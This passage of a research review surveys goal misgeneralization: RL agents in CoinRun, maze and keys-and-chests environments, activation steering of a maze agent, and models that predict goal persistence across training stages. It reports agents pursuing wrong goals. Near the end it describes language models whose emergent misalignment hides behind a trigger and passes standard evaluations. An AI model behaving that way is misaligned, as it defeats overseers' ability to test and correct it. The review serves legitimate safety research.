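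Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm and a network with memory, averaging over 10 training runs. Their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. A further rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), found that its standard agent did only 3.63% better than a baseline, and suggests that even this gain may have come from avoiding hazards. It reports correct generalization for a different agent, which kept learning in the test levels without reward information. This condition is easier than the original, but realistic for an agent that can keep learning after people start to use it.

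PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, whose estimates of future reward guide the actor's training. In CoinRun, the two learned different things. On a set of 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going through it all 114 times it got there. Someone who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would aim for the wall, when it had learned to go right.

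### Cheese, colours and keys

The maze agent is a mouse that earns its reward by reaching cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. In the test, the cheese could be anywhere, and the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

Here the researchers placed the cheese at random within a square region in the corner and varied its width from 1 to 16 squares. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer guarantees finding the cheese when the region is several squares wide. No training maze had cheese far from the corner, whereas the 2,000 altered CoinRun levels could have a coin anywhere. However, Shah and colleagues' agents learned to find coins well outside the range they had trained on, so this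 difference can't be the whole explanation.

In a second version of the maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. In testing, the line was replaced with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. The training reward did not distinguish color from shape, so this is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

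Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a narrower cause for the agent's behaviour than a general preference for colour over shape. They first noticed that the original test was flawed because the program shrinks the screen before the agent sees it, which made lines invisible about half of the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects, used a small maze with no dead ends, and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most of the first 100 still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

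Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, and the agent receives the red, green and blue parts of the image as separate grids of numbers. An agent that had learned to spot the yellow line in the green grid would also respond to a green line, while one that had learned to spot it in the red grid would not. Either grid works in training, and which one an agent came to use depended on the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and its training levels. This is only a partial explanation, because an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. Of another 512 agents, all trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated well. A designer who tests one trained agent may therefore learn little about another trained by the same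 procedure with a different seed.

In the keys and chests game, the agent moves through a maze and collects keys, each of which opens one chest. It earns a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already held.

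Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because keys turn up more often than rewards. They report a much lower average return in the test mazes than in training, but the two kinds of maze might not offer the same total reward, so the agent's detours are better evidence of what it learned than its returns are. Langosco and colleagues did not mix the two kinds of maze in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* later did so to test regret-based training, using mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests and mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests.

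### A forest that the agent cut down

In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, nobody changes the environment between training and test. An agent earns a reward for each tree it chops in a small grid world. Trees grow back faster when more are standing, and very slowly when none are left. The agent learns continuously in a world that never resets, so the best policy is to chop sparingly when trees are scarce.

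At first, the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually 10 trees. Its reward rose as it got better at chopping, but it then cut down every tree in most copies of the world and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when there were six or fewer, and the forest recovered. In runs where trees could not grow back from zero, the agent still cut down the last one, which no later learning could undo.

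Until the collapse, chopping more had always earned more reward, so "chop as fast as possible" fitted the agent's experience as well as "chop sustainably" did. The two goals differed only once the agent chopped well enough to deplete the forest. The agent could also be described as having the right goal but not yet knowing how slowly a thin forest regrows, which would make this an estimation error, like that of the simulated car that ran a red light. Shah and colleagues' definition depends only on behaviour, so it covers the example under either description.

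### Inside the maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents in detail. During training, the cheese had always been within the top-right 5 by 5 squares. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner, and occasionally to neither.

To find out whether this was predictable, they ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. There is only one direct route between any two squares of these mazes, so the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at a single fork, which the researchers call the decision square. They discarded mazes without such a fork and mazes with the cheese in the training region. This left 5,239. Someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model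 for predicting a choice between two outcomes, was right 82.4% of the time on mazes held back for testing. It used three distances:

- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps along the maze
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line

The larger each distance was, the less likely the agent was to go to the cheese. The model made a bit more than a third fewer errors than the constant guess, so the choice was only partly predictable. Without the distance from the cheese to the corner, accuracy fell to 75.9%. Dropping either of the other distances lowered it by less than one percentage point. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even among mazes with the same number of steps, although it would make no difference to an agent that aimed only to arrive soon. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing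 cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it, but they are more confident about the effect of steps than about that of straight-line distance.

The researchers then looked at the network itself, which has 3.5 million parameters and processes the picture as a stack of grids called channels. About halfway through, there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers called activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. By looking at pictures of the channels, they found 11 with high activations at the position of the cheese.

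A channel could activate at the cheese's location without affecting what the agent does. To test whether these 11 channels affect the agent's actions, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should change the agent's actions only when the cheese is somewhere else in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else and in 11% when it was in the same place. The changes when the cheese was in the same place indicate that the channels also carry some other information.

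A broader test gave weaker support. The replacement changed action probabilities by an average of 1.26% across all the free squares of 30 mazes when the other maze's cheese was in a random place, and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Replacing 11 randomly chosen other channels changed them by 0.5% to 0.6%. The averages are probably small because the cheese makes no difference at most squares. But replacing the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect than replacing random ones even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weaker than they would expect if the channels conveyed only the cheese's position.

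*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a study of the same network, found channels in the last convolutional layer that correspond to directions such as "go up" and "go right". Following these channels led to the cheese when it was in the training region, but often led to the top-right corner when it was elsewhere. Some of the failure may therefore occur after the network has located the cheese, when it turns locations into directions.

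### Redirecting the agent with one number

If the agent goes where a channel is active, editing the channel should redirect it. Mini and colleagues chose one of the 11, channel 55, and set a single activation to +5.5 while the network was running. The position of that activation in the 16 by 16 grid corresponds to a place in the maze, and the agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. The edit left the weights unchanged, so it works as a makeshift goal input for an agent that was built without one.

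To measure how well this worked, they took the cheese out of the mazes and aimed the agent at each square in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent gave to the t moves on the direct route,

P = [ π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁) ]^(1/t).

Taking the t-th root makes long and short routes comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If a ten-move route has a score of 0.647, the chance that the agent walks it without a wrong or wasted move is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%. At 0.695, it is about 2.6%. The agent reaches the end of the route more often than this because it can stray and come back, but its success rate can't be calculated from the score.

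The edits worked best for squares near the route from the agent's starting place, at the bottom left, to the top-right corner. They worked less well for squares further from this route and in larger mazes. They raised the average score at every distance, but the score was lower to begin with for squares further away. Real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

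The researchers also ran the network on a maze with the cheese and again without it, and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if there were none. This also worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. Adding the cheese vector had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector together produced both effects.

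### Two goals or one habit

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. The evidence for this is that its attractions to the cheese and to the corner can be altered separately, and the two changes combine without cancelling out. The agent also navigates competently towards either one.

But a single rule, to go up and to the right and turn towards the cheese when it is close, would produce much of the same behaviour. This rule would have earned nearly full reward in training, where the cheese was always near the corner. Neither of the two supposed goals fits the agent's behaviour as well. An agent whose only goal was the corner would have missed cheese elsewhere in the 5 by 5 region, and one whose only goal was cheese would have no reason to leave it behind in a new maze. The rule also explains why the distance from the cheese to the corner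 best predicts the agent's choice.

The edits are inconclusive because most of them could be changing what the agent detects rather than its goals. If someone moves the printer's mark on an office robot's map, the robot goes to a different place but is still looking for the printer. Subtracting the cheese vector has much the same effect as hiding the cheese. If the vector measured how much the agent wants cheese, adding it should have made the agent pursue cheese more strongly, but it didn't. One counterargument is that a network this simple may use the same signal for where the cheese is and where to go, with no separate signal for wanting the cheese.

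Langosco and colleagues have a formal test for whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares two explanations of a path, one in which an agent heads for a particular square and one in which a "device" follows a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is directly in front of it. The test calculates how probable the path is under each explanation, averaged over all possible squares or rules. In simulations on a 20 by 20 grid, the probability of "agent" was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The test can therefore separate wrong goals from incompetence, but it can't distinguish two goals from one rule with a condition, because a mouse that heads for the cheese in one maze and the corner in another would be classed as an agent in both mazes either way.

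The single rule is more useful for predicting failures, because it implies that the agent will go wrong when the cheese is far from both the corner and the fork. It also points to a remedy, which is to train with cheese in such places. Describing the agent as having two goals is more useful to someone who wants to weaken one attraction and leave the other alone, and here the evidence supports that description in one direction for each attraction.

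### Small networks and ambiguous levels

One objection is that researchers built these failures. They trained small networks on levels where two goals earned the same reward, so the networks couldn't distinguish the intended goal from the other. Langosco and colleagues accept that if the training levels don't determine the goal, the result depends on what is easiest for the network to learn. Shah and colleagues add that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

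That is a good objection to any estimate of how often the problem occurs, but a weaker reason to dismiss the problem. In the 5 by 5 mazes, going to the corner was already an imperfect way to get the cheese, but the agent still relied on it. In keys and chests, the agent was never rewarded during training for collecting a key.

A bigger network would not remove an ambiguity in the data. Shah and colleagues' Gopher example, in which the model generated a question about what 6 was, involved a network with 280 billion parameters. They also describe a flight-booking assistant that has no neural network. It looks for weights on cost, stops and night flights that explain a customer's past bookings. The customer dislikes all three, especially stops, and has twice booked an expensive direct night flight. Weights that favour expensive night flights explain those bookings as well as the customer's real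 preferences do, and an assistant that settles on them will choose the worst flight on the next list.

This failure is harder to show when researchers haven't deliberately set it up. Shah and colleagues offer InstructGPT as a possible case. This language model, trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and applied this to a harmful one. However, the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. If so, the fault was in the feedback, and the case isn't an example of this failure.

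Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on ordinary Atari games that were not deliberately made ambiguous. They altered the games' memory to create variants that should be no harder for a person, such as a road-crossing game in which all the cars stand still. Across 17 games and about 30 variants, every type of agent lost a significant part of its score, although IMPALA stayed above expert human level on average. In a separate study of 128 people on 15 games, similar simplifications did not reduce scores.

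In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can tell the ball's height from the paddle. If the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, the agent plays worse. The shortcut was part of the standard game, which answers the complaint about artificial levels. But a falling score alone doesn't show goal misgeneralization. The agent may still be trying to win the point but have lost the cue it used to find the ball, which would be a failure of capability.

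### Reading plans and steering choices

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analysed a network with memory that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Each of the network's "path channels" stands for a direction, and a high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box there in that direction. The network plans by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. Obstacles put negative values into the channels, which erase the last few steps of a blocked path and let another path form. An observer could therefore read the planned route before the boxes move, whereas the cheese channels reveal only the location of a single object.

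Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, describe a case where editing activations by subtraction failed. They trained an agent to cross a small grid by either of two routes, then tried to make it prefer the upper one without changing its weights. One common method averages the activations from runs along the wanted route, subtracts the average from runs along the unwanted route, and adds the difference to the network's activations. With this method, the agent took the upper route 41% of the time, compared with 43% before.

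The method fails because the agent sees the same picture at the fork whichever way it is about to go, so its activations are the same and their difference is zero. Activations at later squares do differ, but the difference reflects where the agent has got to, not what made it go there. The cheese vector avoided this problem because it was the difference in activations between two pictures, one with cheese and one without.

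Poupart and colleagues use the actions instead. They score a few runs with a temporary reward for the behaviour they want and compute

v = E[ ρₜ (Gₜ − b(oₜ)) ∇ₕ log π(aₜ|oₜ) ].

Here oₜ is what the agent observes, Gₜ is the temporary reward from that step on, and b is a baseline that reduces random variation. The factor ρₜ is 1 if the runs are the agent's own. The gradient ∇ₕ gives the change in the activations h that would make the chosen action more likely. For example, say the agent goes up 43% of the time, and going up earns +1 and going down −1. The gradient for the network's "up" score is 0.57 after a move up and −0.43 after a move down. Without the baseline, the average of reward times gradient is 0.43 × 1 × 0.57 + 0.57 × (−1) × (−0.43), or about 0.49. This clearly favours moving up, although the activations at the fork were identical.

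Adding a multiple of v to the activations raised the share of upper routes to 82%, and removing v restores the original agent. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, reached 86%. The steered agent's paths were slightly longer, at 4.54 steps instead of 4.36.

They also tried the method on a chess network that had learned by imitating human players, without reinforcement learning. They made separate vectors for forks, pins and skewers, using 40 puzzles for each tactic. One vector alone multiplied the typical probability of the correct move in its own kind of puzzle by about 1.5, and all three together multiplied it by about 2.2. So the vectors can be combined, but they don't represent cleanly separate goals. If a vector for pins also helps with forks, it has probably captured something more general, such as looking for a forcing move.

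## Agents trained on one goal after another

Langosco and colleagues trained each maze agent on one task and then looked at which goal it had learned. Many agents learn several goals, either at the same time or in successive stages of training. Two studies of small agents examined which of these goals an agent pursues when its instructions don't specify one, and their results seem to conflict. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found the choice "often inexplicable". Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, could predict much of it from the agent's training history.

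### Surroundings that work as a goal input

Dorn and colleagues used a simple environment in which people could specify some goals through an explicit goal input but had no way to specify others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals.

Suppose the office robot's goal input can name the printer or the window but not the green mat, which always lay on the requested square during training. In a new office, the mat lies somewhere else. When someone asks for the printer, the robot sometimes goes there and sometimes goes to the mat. The choice appears random, but perhaps the robot goes to the mat whenever the blinds are open. The blinds would then act as an unintended second goal input. Dorn and colleagues call this implicit goal conditioning, in which subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues. They offer it as a tentative explanation and set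 out to learn which features lead an agent to one goal over another.

A function c(s,g) can represent the goal that the agent actually pursues when it starts in state s and someone asks for g. The goal input works as intended if c(s,g) = g for every starting state. If changing only the blinds changes c(s,g), the blinds act as part of the goal input.

This idea can explain too much. With enough features to choose from, someone could always find a combination that separates the robot's past trips to the printer from its trips to the mat, even if the robot had chosen at random. The explanation is more convincing if the features predict the robot's choice in offices it has not visited yet, and if changing one feature alone changes where it goes. For Mini and colleagues' mouse, the three distances that helped to predict its choice between cheese and corner worked to some extent as an implicit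 goal input, but much of the choice remained unexplained.

### Mazes with one or two stages of training

Brown and Young looked for the explanation in the agents' training history. Their agents had no goal input, so any preference between goals had to come from training. Each episode used a newly generated 8-by-8 grid maze with one goal object, which the agent saw as an image. The agent received +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. The episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached the object.

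The goal objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), for 12 combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each for 3 million steps with PPO, the algorithm that Langosco and colleagues had used. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue in this second stage because red and blue each occupy a single colour channel of the image, so they expected blue to give the same results as red. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. For the modelling described below, they added 190 agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward, for a total of 298.

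To test an agent, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one it reached first, or whether it reached neither. There were 24 test objects, some with a new colour (green) or one of two new shapes, which made 276 possible pairs. They tested each agent in 100 mazes for every pair.

Most of these pairs have no right answer. For example, training an agent on red crosses doesn't specify whether it should prefer a green ring to a black plus. It is goal misgeneralization if a designer wanted the agent to pursue its latest goal and the agent instead passes that goal to reach an older one. The rest of the test measures how agents generalize, which is a broader question than how often they fail.

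### Scoring an agent's preferences

Brown and Young summarised each agent's 276 results by giving every object an Elo score, a kind of rating best known from chess. If two objects have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted chance that the agent reaches A rather than B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance and a lead of 400 points to 91%. "Neither object" also counts as a competitor, with a fixed score of zero, so the agent would fail to reach an object with a negative score more often than it would reach it. Most objects scored below zero on average.

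The scores rest on Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that the odds of the agent choosing one object over another depend only on the difference in their scores. If the agent favours A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, it must therefore favour A over C by 6 to 1. No set of scores could describe an agent that favoured A over B, B over C and C over A.

Brown and Young tested the assumption by fitting each agent's scores to three quarters of its pairs, then using them to predict which object the agent reached more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. So if we know how often an agent reached a red ring and a blue cross when each was paired with other objects, we can usually tell which of the two it prefers, even though nothing in the training rewarded this consistency.

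The scores behind this figure come from the agent's own choices, so the figure involves no prediction from training. It also doesn't mean that agents pursued the intended goal 90% of the time. An agent could produce consistent scores without comparing goals in any deep sense, for example by steering towards whatever activates its network's object detectors most strongly.

### What the first stage leaves behind

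Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that share a feature, such as all red objects, to estimate how much an agent values that feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and the cross was the strongest feature. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and valued diamonds only slightly. Black was the weakest of the trained features, probably because the maze walls are also black.

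Brown and Young connect the preference for shape to earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, and their agent chose a yellow gem over a red line after training on yellow lines. Which feature an agent follows seems to depend heavily on how the objects are drawn and how the image reaches the network, so a designer can't rely on agents preferring shape to colour in other settings.

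Goals from the first stage also persisted. One agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour came to value crosses, but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, features found only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents never trained on them. Agents trained on a greater variety of features also pursued more kinds of objects. One likely reason the old preferences persisted is that, without distractors, the second stage contained only the new goal, so an agent that still preferred blue diamonds lost no reward. This persistence comes from changes to the network's weights in training, unlike goal drift, which happens within a single task.

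When two successive goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about what was new in the second one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Heading for red things already earned the reward in the new mazes, which left little pressure to learn about shape.

An agent's reward usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. In some cases it didn't drop at all, because the new goal had a feature that the agent was already pursuing. A smooth transition can therefore mislead anyone monitoring training, because the agent may be earning reward by pursuing its old goal.

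The order of the training stages matters when two goals share a feature. Brown and Young compared pairs of agents that had trained on the same two goals in opposite orders. The agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Simulating training with ten numbers

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young developed latent policy gradients, a method that predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training, without using its network. The method replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten hidden, or latent, numbers and simulates how training would change these numbers.

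An object is a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. Its value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table of numbers called the saliency matrix. S determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and how far training on one feature spills over to another. The values then give the probabilities of the agent's choices. With a single object in the maze, the chance p that the agent reaches it is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). With two objects, their chances and the chance of reaching neither are in the proportions e^(v_A) : e^(v_B) : 1.

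The next step is to simulate a training stage. A real agent adjusts millions of weights to earn more reward. The simulation adjusts w to increase

J = p + τ h(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The first term is the chance of reaching the training goal. The second is an entropy term, which is largest when p is one half and so pulls p toward one half. Without the entropy term, the value of the goal, v, would keep growing as long as the simulation ran, but the term stops this growth when v reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, so v stops growing at about 1.43, where p is about 81%.

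The simulation takes 100 small steps for each stage, each in the direction that increases J fastest. The next stage starts from the final values of w, so an early goal can influence later learning. If a stage has a distractor, p becomes the chance of reaching the goal with the distractor present, so the simulated training can also lower the value of the distractor's features.

All the agents share the same S, τ and starting value for w, which total 57 numbers. Brown and Young chose these by simulating the training of many agents, comparing the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjusting the numbers to reduce the error. The ten numbers in each agent's w follow entirely from its training history and are never fitted to that agent.

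### Working through a change of order

When there is no distractor, the effect of a whole stage has a compact form. If training on goal g runs until the values settle, the value of any object or feature x changes by

v(x) ← v(x) + [1/τ − v(g)] × K(x,g) / K(g,g).

The bracketed term is how far the goal's value is below its final level. K(x,g) measures the similarity of x and g, and comes from multiplying S by its transpose. A feature's value rises more if the feature is similar to the goal, and all values change less if the goal is already valuable when the stage begins.

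With the fitted numbers, each unit of shortfall for a red cross adds 0.67 to the value of "cross" and 0.33 to "red", and subtracts 0.04 from "diamond". For a red diamond, each unit adds 0.56 to "red" and 0.44 to "diamond", and subtracts 0.14 from "cross".

Suppose all values start at zero and the agent trains on red diamonds. The shortfall is 1.43, so "red" rises to 0.80 and "diamond" to 0.63, while "cross" falls to −0.20. A red cross is then worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 before the agent has trained on one. When the agent next trains on red crosses, the shortfall is only 0.83, which raises "cross" by 0.56 to 0.36. If the agent instead trains on red crosses first, "cross" rises to 0.97 and falls only slightly when the agent then trains on red diamonds.

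| Training | Value of "red" | Value of "cross" | Value of "diamond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

Adding the values of colour and shape shows that each agent somewhat prefers the goal it learned first to the one it trained on last. The agent that trained on the diamond first values a red diamond at 1.67 and a red cross at 1.43. The agent that trained on the cross first values a red diamond at 1.43 and a red cross at 1.86. When they reach either object, the first agent should choose the diamond 56% of the time and the second should choose the cross 61% of the time. Starting from the slightly negative values that Brown and Young fitted, instead of zero, raises these figures to 61% and 73%.

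These percentages come from the simplified model for this pair, and the real agents may differ. But the low value for a cross that is learned second matches what Brown and Young measured. They note a resemblance to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts a similar effect called blocking. In blocking, an animal that already expects food when it hears a tone learns little about a light that is later switched on together with the tone.

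### How accurate the predictions are

Brown and Young measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted chances of the three outcomes match the observed ones. Predicting a one-in-three chance for each outcome gives an error of 0.368, and latent policy gradients reduce this to 0.151. Fitting separate scores directly to each agent's choices gives 0.092, the lowest error any Boltzmann-rational model can achieve here, but this requires 7,152 numbers, and the scores can't be used to predict an agent's choices from its training. Latent policy gradients therefore achieve almost four fifths of the possible reduction in error from uniform guessing to that limit.

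It also identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs without a near-tie. Brown and Young used the same agents to fit the 57 numbers, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy on new cases. It falls to 79.03% when the attempts that reached neither object are left out and the rest are rescaled. In a fairer test, which held back a quarter of the training histories at a time, the error rose only slightly, to 0.153.

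The histories held back in that test were similar to those used for fitting, but Brown and Young also tried the method on kinds of training it had not been fitted to. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and applied it to agents with two, the error rose to 0.185, which is clearly worse but still about half the 0.378 error of guessing on those agents. When they fitted it to agents trained without distractors and applied it to agents trained with them, the error was 0.154, about as good as before. Both tests used the same mazes, shapes and colours, and no agent had more than two stages of training.

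Simpler versions of the model help show which parts of the training history matter. A version based only on the last stage had an error of 0.204, compared with 0.151 for the full model, so the earlier stage clearly matters. A version that included both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.153. The order of training can reverse a preference between two particular objects, as in the example above, but it accounts for little of the variation across all pairs. Brown and Young add that their model may not fully capture the effect of order.

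### Is the choice of goal inexplicable?

The two studies disagree partly because one concerns average behaviour and the other individual choices. Brown and Young predict how often an agent reaches each object over 100 random mazes. If an agent chooses the cross in 60 of them, a prediction of 60% is perfect, even if nobody can explain why it chose the cross in one maze and the diamond in another. Dorn and colleagues looked for features of particular mazes that could explain such choices, such as which object is closer. These features mostly average out over many mazes, so Brown and Young's predictions can be accurate without them.

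Brown and Young also deliberately simplified the problem. Their objects differed only in colour and shape, and the researchers knew in advance that these were the features to model. In a less controlled environment, someone would first have to discover which features the agent responds to, as Dorn and colleagues were trying to do. A model based on colour and shape would be of little use if the agent were responding to something else, such as the blinds.

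A more serious gap is that Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. Two agents with the same history always get the same prediction, but they may not behave the same way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line on a black background, changing only the random seed. Given a red line and a green line, roughly as many agents preferred red as preferred green, although many had no strong preference. The best single prediction for all of them would be about 50% for each line, which would be badly wrong for an agent with a strong preference. Brown and Young argue that the symmetries among their many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. That is reasonable support for the average patterns, but it doesn't show how much retraining would change any one agent.

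A consistent ranking does not explain how an agent chooses between objects. One of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Scores for each object could describe this ranking, but the ranking did not fit the researchers' account, in which agents find the goal mainly through one colour channel. They suggest that this agent may have learned to recognise the line shape, with a weaker preference for green, but they did not establish how the agent made its choices.

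The evidence supports a qualified version of Brown and Young's conclusion. Training history predicts much about which goals an agent will tend to pursue, if someone knows the relevant features and has many similar agents from which to estimate their strength. It does not yet predict what a particular agent will do in a particular place, which a person responsible for a robot often needs to know.

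### From mazes to systems trained in many stages

Brown and Young are interested in mazes because of language models, which developers typically train first on large amounts of text, then on examples of good answers, and then with one or more kinds of reinforcement learning. Some of these stages are meant to shape the values the system acts on. Training hundreds of large models while systematically varying the stages would be too expensive, but small agents make such an experiment possible.

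The maze experiments show that a goal can survive a later stage in which the agent performs well, so good performance in the last stage is weak evidence that the agent has given up its earlier goals. They don't show how strong these effects are in a large model. Brown and Young used one algorithm, one type of network and the same kind of task in both stages. They also cite research suggesting that much longer training might weaken the influence of early goals and dominant features. The variation between seeds may also occur in larger models. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite work by Sellam and colleagues in which larger language models with different seeds differed on a test of gender bias.

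Language models also show a more complicated form of persistence than the one in the mazes. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in many other areas. The researchers tested three remedies: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training afterwards on examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour. With all three, the models could look fine in standard evaluations and still misbehave broadly when the context contained a certain trigger. These models learned from examples rather than rewards, so the study does not directly test Brown and Young's findings.

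In *Conditional misalignment*, as in Brown and Young's maze study, behaviour from an earlier stage of training persists, and something in the surroundings determines whether it appears, as Dorn and colleagues proposed in theirs. Brown and Young's main model cannot represent such a trigger, because it gives a feature the same value whatever accompanies it. A version in which pairs of features could interact predicted their agents' choices less well, so the simpler assumption suits these mazes, but it may not suit a language model. Brown and Young could also test all 276 pairs of their 24 objects, but *Conditional misalignment* reports that triggers can be hard to predict or list in advance, so an evaluator has no equivalent set of tests to run.

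## Choosing training environments that expose a wrong goal

One proposed remedy for goal misgeneralization is to have a program search during training for situations that would reveal a wrong goal and show the agent more of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a theory of why this should work and tests it in three grid worlds. The theory compares two training objectives, one based on the agent's average performance and the other on its worst shortfall.

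### Average return and worst-case regret

A level θ is one version of the environment, such as a maze with particular walls, a piece of cheese and a starting square for the mouse. Write V(π,θ) for the expected return of policy π in that level. Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed distribution Λ and looks for the policy with the highest average return,

max over π of E[ V(π,θ) ], with θ drawn from Λ.

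This is the maximum expected value objective. The alternative uses regret, the gap between the best achievable return in a level, V*(θ), and the return the policy gets there:

G(π,θ) = V*(θ) − V(π,θ).

The minimax expected regret objective looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible,

min over π of max over θ of G(π,θ).

Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99 training mazes out of 100 and somewhere else in the remaining one. A mouse scores 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Mouse A always runs to the corner, so its wrong goal lowers its average score by at most 0.01, to 0.99. Mouse B goes for the cheese but gets lost on 2% of its attempts in every maze, so it averages 0.98. Mouse A has the higher average return despite its wrong goal, but its worst-case regret is far worse. Its regret is 1 in a maze where the cheese is off its route,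 while Mouse B's is never more than 0.02.

An adversary is a program that selects levels where the agent's regret is high. It would always show mouse A mazes with the cheese outside the corner, instead of once in a hundred mazes. If A then learned to avoid the corner, its regret would rise in mazes with cheese in the corner, and the adversary would select those again.

### What the two theorems guarantee

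Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so both theorems assume only that the trained policy comes within some margin ε of the best value of the training objective. Training might produce any policy within that margin.

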